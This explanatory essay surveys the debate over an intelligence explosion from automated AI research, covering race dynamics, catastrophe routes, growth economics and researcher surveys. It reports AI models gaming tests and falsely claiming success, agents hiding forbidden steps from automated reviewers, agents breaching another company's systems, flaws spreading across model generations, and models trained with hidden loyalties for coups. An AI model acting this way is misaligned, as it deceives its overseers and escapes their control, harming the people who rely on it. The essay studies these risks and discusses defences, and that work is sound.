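Amodei supports American controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He says the controls allow democracies to negotiate safety agreements "from a position of strength". In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Export controls may raise that level by lengthening the American lead, but they may also make China more hostile. If the lead and the enmity both doubled, the safety level would stay the same.

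On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two sides planned another exchange by November, but neither accepted a limit on what its labs may build.

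An incident channel could matter even so, especially if MAIM describes how the two countries already think. When a large training run fails, its owner may not know at first whether the cause was a software fault or a foreign attack, and a quick way to ask the other country could prevent a dangerous guess. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a hopeful precedent. They agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles nine years later, though there may not be that much time with AI.

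### The case against a ban

Some people alarmed by recursive self-improvement want to go further than pacing and stop labs from using AI to improve AI. Dean Ball argues against this on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He compares the fear of self-improvement to the climate movement's shift from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general, which he considers a mistake. He wants laws against strong recursion, in which people lose control of the research, but not against weak recursion.

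Ball accepts that weak recursion could still make models much more dangerous. He replies first that the dangerous abilities are also the useful ones. An AI good enough at chemistry to design a poison can also design new materials, and the biology that could help make a weapon could also transform medicine. The flaws that AI finds in software already existed, and hostile governments may know about some of them. Second, he argues that safety work now depends on AI. Labs use it to watch their agents for misbehaviour, protect their networks and study how models work inside, so a ban might leave them with powerful models and fewer ways to control them. He also thinks that advocates of a ban ignore the harm it would do to American growth and security.

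Instead of a ban, he supports requiring the largest labs to admit outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents even when they cause no harm, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits of their safety practices. Most of this resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised, but a law could make these measures binding.

Ball argues persuasively against a total ban, which would also be very hard to police because it would have to cover every programmer at a lab who uses a coding assistant. His argument is weaker against a speed limit. His rules mainly keep people in charge of the research and let outsiders see what is going on. Anthropic's prospectus describes a different problem, in which people remain in charge but models improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Governments could respond by limiting the size of training runs or requiring a minimum time for testing,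 while labs continued to use AI for safety research. Ball's point about competition would still apply, because a limit in one country would let labs elsewhere catch up.

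## How could it end in catastrophe?

Faster AI research could lead to catastrophe in four ways. AI systems could end up with aims that nobody intended and escape human control. Attackers could get powerful AI before anyone has prepared defences against it. A small group could use AI workers to seize power without other people's help. Or a government could go to war to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage. In each case, faster research makes some steps more dangerous, but others would be dangerous at any pace, so slowing down would remove only part of the risk.

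### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Loss of control starts with AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors, including the practice tasks, the graders and the safety tests. Suppose one of these systems has learned to produce work that looks good to a reviewer, whether or not it is good. The grader it writes for the next model gives high marks to answers that look good. The next model picks up the same aim and writes the graders for its own successor. Eventually, without anyone having to plan it, a model with the wrong aim is capable enough to resist correction, perhaps because it runs the security of its own data centre.

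People could break the chain at any point if they understood the work, but the faster it moves, the harder it is to understand. If 300 people monitored the 30,000 or more agents working inside Anthropic, each person would have less than five minutes a day for each agent. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that oversight breaks down at this sort of scale. He also expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment, the research into making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended. Labs can quickly check with a benchmark whether a model has become more capable, but they can't safely test how it behaves when it has a real chance to do serious harm.

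The flaw would be dangerous at any pace, because a lab that spent thirty years on the same steps without understanding them any better could end up with the same flawed model.

Small risks add up over many generations of AI. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended aims. The chance that the aims survive twenty generations is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, whether those generations take ten years or ten months. Speed matters only if it changes that 98%, for example by leaving less time for testing.

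Nobody has measured the 0.98. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every time, that each error is independent of the others, and that nobody ever corrects one. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption (invented numbers) | Chance that the twentieth generation has the intended aims |
|---|---|
| 2% risk each time, independent, never corrected | 67% |
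| The risk grows by a tenth with each generation | 30% |
| People catch and fix nine in ten flawed models before using them | 96% |
| A flawed model's successor regains the intended aims one time in four | 93% |
| A single shared cause, with a 2% chance of affecting every generation | 98% |

Correcting a flaw helps greatly if the lab does it before using the model. Correcting it later is less reassuring than the 93 per cent suggests, because there is still a 33 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty models was flawed. That may not matter if the flawed model only writes bad code, but it does if the model can prevent its own repair.

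A shared cause makes the chain look safest, because the flaw appears either everywhere or nowhere, but it also makes the flaw harder to find. Suppose a lab runs three safety tests, each of which misses a flawed model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in ten if they fail because of the same mistaken assumption.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They worry that a lab could become confident that a dangerous model is safe even if none of its research agents is trying to deceive anyone. Copies of one model share their training and data, so they are likely to share blind spots. Training them to please human reviewers removes only the mistakes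 that reviewers notice.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that a lab that is wrong about alignment may find out only after it has put the model to work. Science usually corrects its mistakes in the end, but this one could do harm first. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but that mistake could not hurt anyone before the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 made them give it up.

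There is some evidence that AI models misreport their work. When OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of attempts. Evaluators caught these cases, so the figures can't show how many errors go unnoticed or whether these errors accumulate from one model to the next.

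### Can AI do the safety research too?

If AI can speed up research into capabilities, it may also speed up the work of finding and fixing bad aims. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, reward hacking and caving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, chose a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked the scores on three to five safety tests before trying again.

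For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

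The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is partly due to luck. The agents were also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but undetected cheating could remain in the results.

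The study's main limit is that it covers only the "well-characterized" failures in its title, which somebody already knew to look for and had built a test for. The results are good news about these known flaws. If agents can fix them cheaply, a lab can do so for every new model, and the risk per generation should fall.

The harder job is to judge whether a model more capable than any before it will behave well when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for that kind of judgement. Researchers could use problems with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into parts small enough for people to check. Neither method is reliable yet, and breaking the work into parts doesn't solve the problem of combining all the evidence into one verdict.

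In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and in the best-known case they broke into another company's systems. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that case unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he sees two main differences: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they were not trying to take full control.

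The incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes break rules while pursuing a goal, and that a leading lab's safeguards can fail to stop them. They are not evidence that agents want lasting power, or that a flaw has passed from one generation to another. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He adds that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

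### Attack before defence

AI can do terrible harm while doing exactly what its user wants. In this scenario, a model becomes good enough to help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. Someone with bad intentions pays for access, steals the model, or waits some months for an open model that is nearly as good. The people under attack have not prepared, and the damage spreads faster than they can contain it.

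The speed of AI progress matters mainly because it affects how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose that, at today's pace, an early warning sign appears 24 months before models become dangerous, and that defenders need 18 months to get ready. The table shows what happens if AI progress speeds up, and what happens if AI also cuts the defenders' preparation time to six months. The numbers are invented.

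| Pace of AI progress | Models become dangerous after | Defence takes 18 months | Defence takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 6 months to spare | 18 months to spare |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months exposed | 6 months to spare |
| Ten times as fast | 2.4 months | 15.6 months exposed | 3.6 months exposed |

AI help is enough to keep the defenders ahead at twice today's pace but not at ten times today's pace, where it still shortens the dangerous period a lot.

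How much AI can help defenders depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, as Anthropic's partners could with early access to Mythos. But installing a fix often takes longer than writing it. A hospital may need weeks to install one without interrupting patient care, and some old equipment never gets a fix. Biological defence is slower still, because a vaccine needs trials and factories even if an AI designs it quickly.

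Attackers face physical obstacles too. A chatbot's answer doesn't supply a laboratory, materials or practical skill. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 AI systems, in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology. It finds that AI matches or beats human experts in a growning number of areas. That is a reason for concern, but doing well on a test is not the same as carrying out an attack. The gap is narrower for hacking, because the whole attack can happen on computers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter that academic researchers have built a prototype virus that uses AI models to spread and runs them on the machines it infects.

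Some dangers on this route don't depend on speed. It may always take fewer resources to release a disease than to protect everyone from it. Slower progress would give governments more time to stockpile equipment and screen orders for dangerous materials, but it wouldn't reverse that imbalance.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI produced a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If technology moved ten times as fast, the same amount of change would take a little over two years, but diplomats might not negotiate any faster. Forethought argues that people can't always leave such problems for more advanced AI to solve later, most clearly when a weapon arrives before the AI that could defend against it.

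### Power without consent

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection.

A small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president or chief executive could use AI systems that obey one person to replace people who might refuse an order. A few insiders could train a model to have a loyalty that stays hidden until the army or the government depends on the model. The model could also pass this loyalty on when it helps to train its successors, just as an accidental flaw in its aims could spread. Or the leaders of a project could keep its best system to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design that nobody else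 can match.

Chan and colleagues think one developer could run 20 million AI researchers, several times the number of people who work for the US government, including soldiers. An official who receives an illegal order can resign, stall or call a journalist, but an AI worker would do so only if someone had built it that way.

Rapid progress makes it easier for a small group to have a system that nobody else can match, because a lead of a few months can then equal years of progress at today's pace. With slower research, several companies and governments would probably have similar systems, and each could use its own to resist the others. But replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines would be dangerous even if it took fifty years. A government could do it openly, one department at a time, to save money.

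Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence for this route consists of arguments and comparisons with coups carried out by people. Until there are large numbers of capable robots, the plotters would need people to carry weapons and guard buildings, and those people could change sides. But the plotters would need fewer of them if AI systems had disabled communications and taken over the work of officials who walked out.

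A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and couldn't easily have people supervise them. If the systems had aims of their own, an attempted human coup might end in an AI takeover.

Some researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he is relatively unconcerned about a rogue superintelligence causing human extinction. He fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI while the public loses power, and he wants taxes and regulation to restrain those companies.

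Labs can defend against a coup by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, letting outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single person controls the strongest systems. Anthropic's plan to monitor both its employees and its AI systems for suspicious behaviour could also help. Labs need to have these measures in place before the systems are powerful, because the people who would have to approve them later may be the ones planning to take over.

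### War to stop a rival

A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage may decide to attack while it still can. InfoCom reports that the September 2026 warning includes this danger, and that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could provoke an international conflict.

The idea already appears in policy papers. Clark summarises several options for American strategy, most of them peaceful. Under one called "deterrence", the United States would stop its own frontier development above certain limits, then "prevent and, if necessary, destroy foreign programs". Although this is a proposal and not American policy, a Chinese official who read it would have to consider what Washington might do in a crisis.

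A government could start a war because it wrongly believed an intelligence explosion was about to happen. The other routes to catastrophe need AI to become much more powerful first, but this one could happen with today's technology. Sceptics who think a runaway is impossible therefore still have a reason to worry about how the idea affects governments.

The speed of AI progress affects how long leaders have to think. If they expect a rival's lead to become permanent in ten years, they have time to negotiate, spy and build up their own industry. If they expect it within six months, an attack may look like the only choice. A war would be as destructive either way, particularly between countries with nuclear weapons.

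### Does the harm have to wait for adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that a breakthrough in a lab could suddenly bring disaster. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from how people use it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to get large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of careful testing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that society would have time to adapt even if research in the lab became arbitrarily fast.

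Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect people from AI with bad aims, because an organisation won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They also favour defences that work whoever the attacker is, such as secure infrastructure and tight limits on what any program may access.

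AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI that predicts sepsis, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. The paper argues that adoption matters most in the labs, the government and the military. Labs can use a new model the day it is finished, with few rules to slow them down.

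This is a strong reply because none of the routes to catastrophe requires the whole economy to adopt AI. An attacker needs only one copy of a model. A coup needs AI in the army and a few key offices, and *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis. Loss of control could begin inside the lab that builds the model. In the 2026 incidents, the agents caused harm outside the company before it had released them.

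The argument about early tests is also weaker for AI than for a robot that steals paperclips. A system that has learned to look good to its reviewers will pass those tests, and good results on minor tasks may not predict what it does with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such deception occurs but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve. Chen and colleagues' results give that view some support in the case of flaws that researchers can measure.

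Slow adoption does limit the damage in many cases. A hostile AI would need people to connect it to factories and armies before it could control them, and every bank, power company or ministry that refused to connect it would make a takeover harder. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defences would help on every route to catastrophe except war, but some could take years to build, so attacks could still come first.

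In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He also wrote, in response to Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads, that automating tasks is a long way from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the jobs that are essential but hard to specify, and he welcomes the bottleneck this creates because it keeps people in control.

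Narayanan makes an exception for "full RSI", a closed loop with no people in it, where he thinks human control could break down. He would rather governments regulate that loop than limit computing power. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is now mostly about whether a lab will ever close the loop. He expects the work itself to require people, but a lab in a race has a strong incentive to remove anyone who slows it down.

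## Could the benefits be explosive too?

Economists usually call growth explosive when world output rises by 30 per cent or more in a year, about ten times the usual rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) measures the rise from the highest output of any earlier year, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. At 30 per cent a year the world economy would double in about two years and eight months, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent.

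AI software could improve very quickly without causing explosive economic growth, because growth in the whole economy depends on the share of work that machines can take over. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has since 1870.

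### When output can buy workers

A factory owner who doubles the machines but not the staff raises output by only 23 per cent (2^0.3), assuming typical exponents of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Doubling the workers as well would double output, but an economy can't manufacture people. If AI systems and robots could do every job, the economy could manufacture its workers and pay for them out of what earlier ones produced.

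Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how fast such an economy would grow:

growth = *g* + *sA* − δ

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is what a dollar of machines produces in a year, *g* is how fast *A* improves, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If an economy invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its machines each year, it grows by 3 per cent plus *g* when a dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year, by 11 per cent plus *g* at 80 cents, and by 30 per cent plus *g* at $1.75. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth unless the machines also produce output worth their own cost in about seven months, although growth keeps rising towards that point as long as *A* improves. If machines also do all the research, the equations lead to infinite output at a finite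 date, as the software model does when *r* is above 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of only about 0.32 for *r* in the American economy as a whole. At that value, new ideas alone could not sustain explosive growth. But doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output directly, and doubling research effort raises it by another 25 per cent (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25), so output rises 2.5-fold. Each doubling of the economy then takes about 80 per cent as long as the one before. The acceleration can still be slow. Under this rule, an economy that starts at 3 per cent growth would take more than 90 years to reach 30 per cent, and one that starts at 10 per cent would take about 21.

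A faster route needs only cheap AI workers, not new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If $15,000 bought an AI as productive as an average American worker, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year. The estimate is fragile because explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed. They also left out the cost of robot bodies. But computing prices have been halving roughly every two and a half years.

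### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a hospital has 30 people who diagnose patients, 30 who operate and 30 who provide nursing care. Each group can handle 100 patients a week, and every patient needs all three services. AI then makes diagnosis instant and free. The hospital still treats only 100 patients a week, because the surgeons and nurses are already working at capacity. If the diagnosticians retrain and split evenly between the other two jobs, it can treat 150. If AI also automates surgery and everyone moves into nursing, it can treat 300. The limit set by staff disappears only when machines can do the nursing too.

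Economists call such tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the estimates of *r*, and his Stanford colleague Tonetti calculate how much weak links limit the gains from automation. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3, which means that one task is a poor substitute for another. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2 per cent. Doing the same for all mental work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by about 19 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same change to mental work would more than triple output.

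These figures are for an economy that is otherwise unchanged, like the hospital before anyone retrains. If everyone freed from mental work could move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, the 19 per cent would become 78 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such movement, and in their example, with an elasticity of 0.5, automating nine-tenths of all tasks raises output a hundredfold. This gain would happen only once, but if it arrived over about 17 years, growth would average 30 per cent a year during that period.

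The disagreement is therefore largely about the last tenth of the work and how soon machines could do the rest. Caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old house may remain human work for decades, however fast AI research advances.

### Forecasts that differ a hundredfold

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at their past pace across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need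 people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks.

For the historical half of this work, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum amount by which machines have improved faster than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

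Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that anyone can run with their own assumptions. In it, investment buys chips and AI research, the resulting computing power automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. On the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls "far too aggressive to be plausible". Another result, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, is that investment in computing may exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times its level when GATE was announced.

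*GATE*'s default forecasts are so high partly because, in the model, a single planner with perfect foresight makes every investment. Users can instead model more cautious investors and workers who don't find new jobs. *GATE* also makes automation look easier by treating physical and mental tasks alike and ignoring shortages of training data. But it omits any help AI might give to research in other fields, so its long-run forecasts could be too low.

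Land, energy and law could also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy has room to expand roughly a hundredfold, since people have built on about 1.5 per cent of habitable land and use around a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. They doubt that regulation would hold for long, and point out that England failed to keep its industrial machinery secret between the 1780s and the 1840s, despite banning its export. But it is easier for a country to keep AI out of its own hospitals and courts than to stop a technology from crossing borders. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

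Most economic forecasts are far lower. Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI growth*, lists estimates ranging from 0.15 extra percentage points of growth a year, from the Penn Wharton budget group, to about 30, from Epoch. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a world in which AI by 2030 matches highly competent chief executives and robots can run whole factories. The median economist expected American growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in that world, against 2.5 per cent without that assumption. RAND simulations, which assume the systems are safe, found that growth would average 3.8 points higher with AI that can replace workers completely than with AI that only assists them.

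### Science and medicine

The most attractive promises are about science. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the idea to technology in general with its "century in a decade". Both imply a roughly tenfold speed-up.

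Even if discoveries came that fast, treatments could still lag well behind. Suppose a new drug takes four years in the laboratory, seven in trials and one in regulatory review. If AI made the laboratory work instant, the total would fall from twelve years to eight. Only the drugs it designed in the first two years of a decade would reach patients by the end of that decade.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him. Researchers need about 27,000 patients to show reliably that a drug lowers a death rate from 10 per cent to 9, but fewer than 900 if the drug halves the rate. Better candidates would also fail less often. If half of the drugs that entered trials succeeded, instead of about one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Regulators can move quickly too, as they did with the first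 Covid-19 vaccines, which reached the public within a year. But those trials produced results quickly because the disease was spreading fast. Testing a drug meant to prevent dementia would take longer, because researchers have to wait for dementia to develop in the people who didn't take it.

Outside medicine, the delays come from construction. An AI might design a better reactor in a week, but people would still need years to build it, at least until robots could do the work. A century of progress in a decade is therefore more believable in mathematics, software and other fields with quick experiments than in fields where researchers must wait for people to age or construction to finish.

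Output statistics are a poor guide to the value of these advances. A cheap cure for heart disease might lower measured output, because hospitals would sell fewer operations. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than faster growth. Coey (2025) argues more generally that weak links can keep total growth slow while living standards rise a great deal.

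### Do the gains need an intelligence explosion?

Explosive growth could happen without recursive self-improvement. Aghion and colleagues show that ordinary machines could cause it by gradually taking over more tasks. If tasks can replace one another easily enough, the machines don't have to take over all of them. The cheap-worker argument requires only AI that is about as good as people and easy to copy, not superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was useful to biologists even though it didn't come from a self-improving lab.

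An intelligence explosion would not guarantee explosive growth, because a lab could have far better software while the world still had the same number of nurses, building sites and power stations. It could still bring economic gains forward, for example if AI designed capable robots years earlier, but a slower path would mostly delay those gains.

### Who would receive the gains?

Workers now receive about two-thirds of American output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once machines can do everything, the owners of capital eventually receive all output. Long before that point, wages could fall even as the economy booms. If output rose tenfold while workers' share dropped from 66 per cent to 5, total wages would fall by about a quarter and owners' income would rise 28-fold.

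Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that such a society would have an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. But it might not do so, because workers have often won a larger share by threatening to strike, and that threat has no force when machines can do the job.

The weak links that delay growth also protect wages. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they are better paid, because reading scans is only part of their work. As long as some essential tasks still need people, the people who do them can charge a great deal.

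### Is the gain worth the speed?

Faster AI progress could bring serious risks years before it makes most people much richer. Jones points out that large economic gains must wait until machines can do nearly all the linked tasks, whereas an attacker can cause great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory.

He also puts a dollar value on the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. On this basis, it would be reasonable to spend 5 per cent of national output every year for two decades to remove such a risk, provided the spending worked.

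At the same price, an earlier start can justify only a little risk. Suppose AI will permanently double everyone's income, and racing brings this forward by a year. If each doubling of income adds equally to a person's well-being, that extra year is worth about $60,000, enough to justify a 0.6 per cent added risk of death. A tenfold rise in income would justify about 2 per cent. These estimates cover only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

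Medicine gives a better reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 20 million more deaths than necessary. Raising the risk of extinction by about 0.25 percentage points would cause the same expected number of deaths among people now living. Those who died during the delay could not be compensated later. Anyone who wants to slow down has to show that the delay would lower the risk by at least a comparable amount, and a pause would not do so if it merely let a less careful lab take the lead.

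Dean Ball expects a revolution in biomedicine but writes on Hyperdimensional that no amount of technological progress is worth giving up practical human control. Many medical gains don't depend on fully automating AI research, which is the riskiest step, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. A government could speed up drug trials and pay for AI tools in biology while holding back that automation. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, because the labs don't bear the risks their race imposes on everyone else. He thinks $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of American output, would be easy to justify.

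## How seriously do researchers take it?

Most AI researchers treat an intelligence explosion as a real possibility, but fewer than half have called it likely. By 2026, some of the field's best-known scientists were asking governments to prepare for one, while others thought today's methods could never produce it.

### A decade of surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those they contacted replied, 352 people in all. Respondents read an argument that ran roughly like this: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. They then judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. *When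 Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

If everyone's true opinion was in the middle of the range they chose, the average was about 43 per cent.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It reached authors from more conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied. Opinion on this argument had hardly moved, even though ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, reports that 53 per cent gave the argument at least even odds. That slightly overstates their support, because the "about even" answer included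 probabilities as low as 41 per cent.

The question is narrower than whether researchers believe in an intelligence explosion. It is about what would follow *if* AI did nearly all research, not whether or when that will happen. It also covers technology in general, including reactors and drugs as well as software. A researcher could expect AI software to improve ten times as fast and still reject the argument, because factories and clinical trials would slow progress in other technologies.

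Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought this unlikely within two years (a 20 per cent chance) but likely within thirty (80 per cent).

Wording can change the answers greatly. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the question was about making every *occupation* fully automatable, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A single date quoted from these surveys can therefore mislead unless the question is given with it.

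### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their expectations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance that it happens by 2050.

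Those dates are weak evidence of when AI could take over AI research, because a system could design better algorithms long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants.

Panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, so their answers are easy to misread. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a reader describes a question about AI progress by 2030. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say progress had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of that scenario, then corrected its report. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be slower and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

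### What researchers say in private

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people about automated AI research in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

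The people who agreed to talk were unusually interested in the subject. The team invited 182 researchers, many of whom it found through paper searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", workshops on self-improving models, and a training programme for AI safety researchers. Claude sorted the answers into the categories used in the paper's charts, which is awkward because Anthropic makes Claude and the study covers views about companies such as Anthropic.

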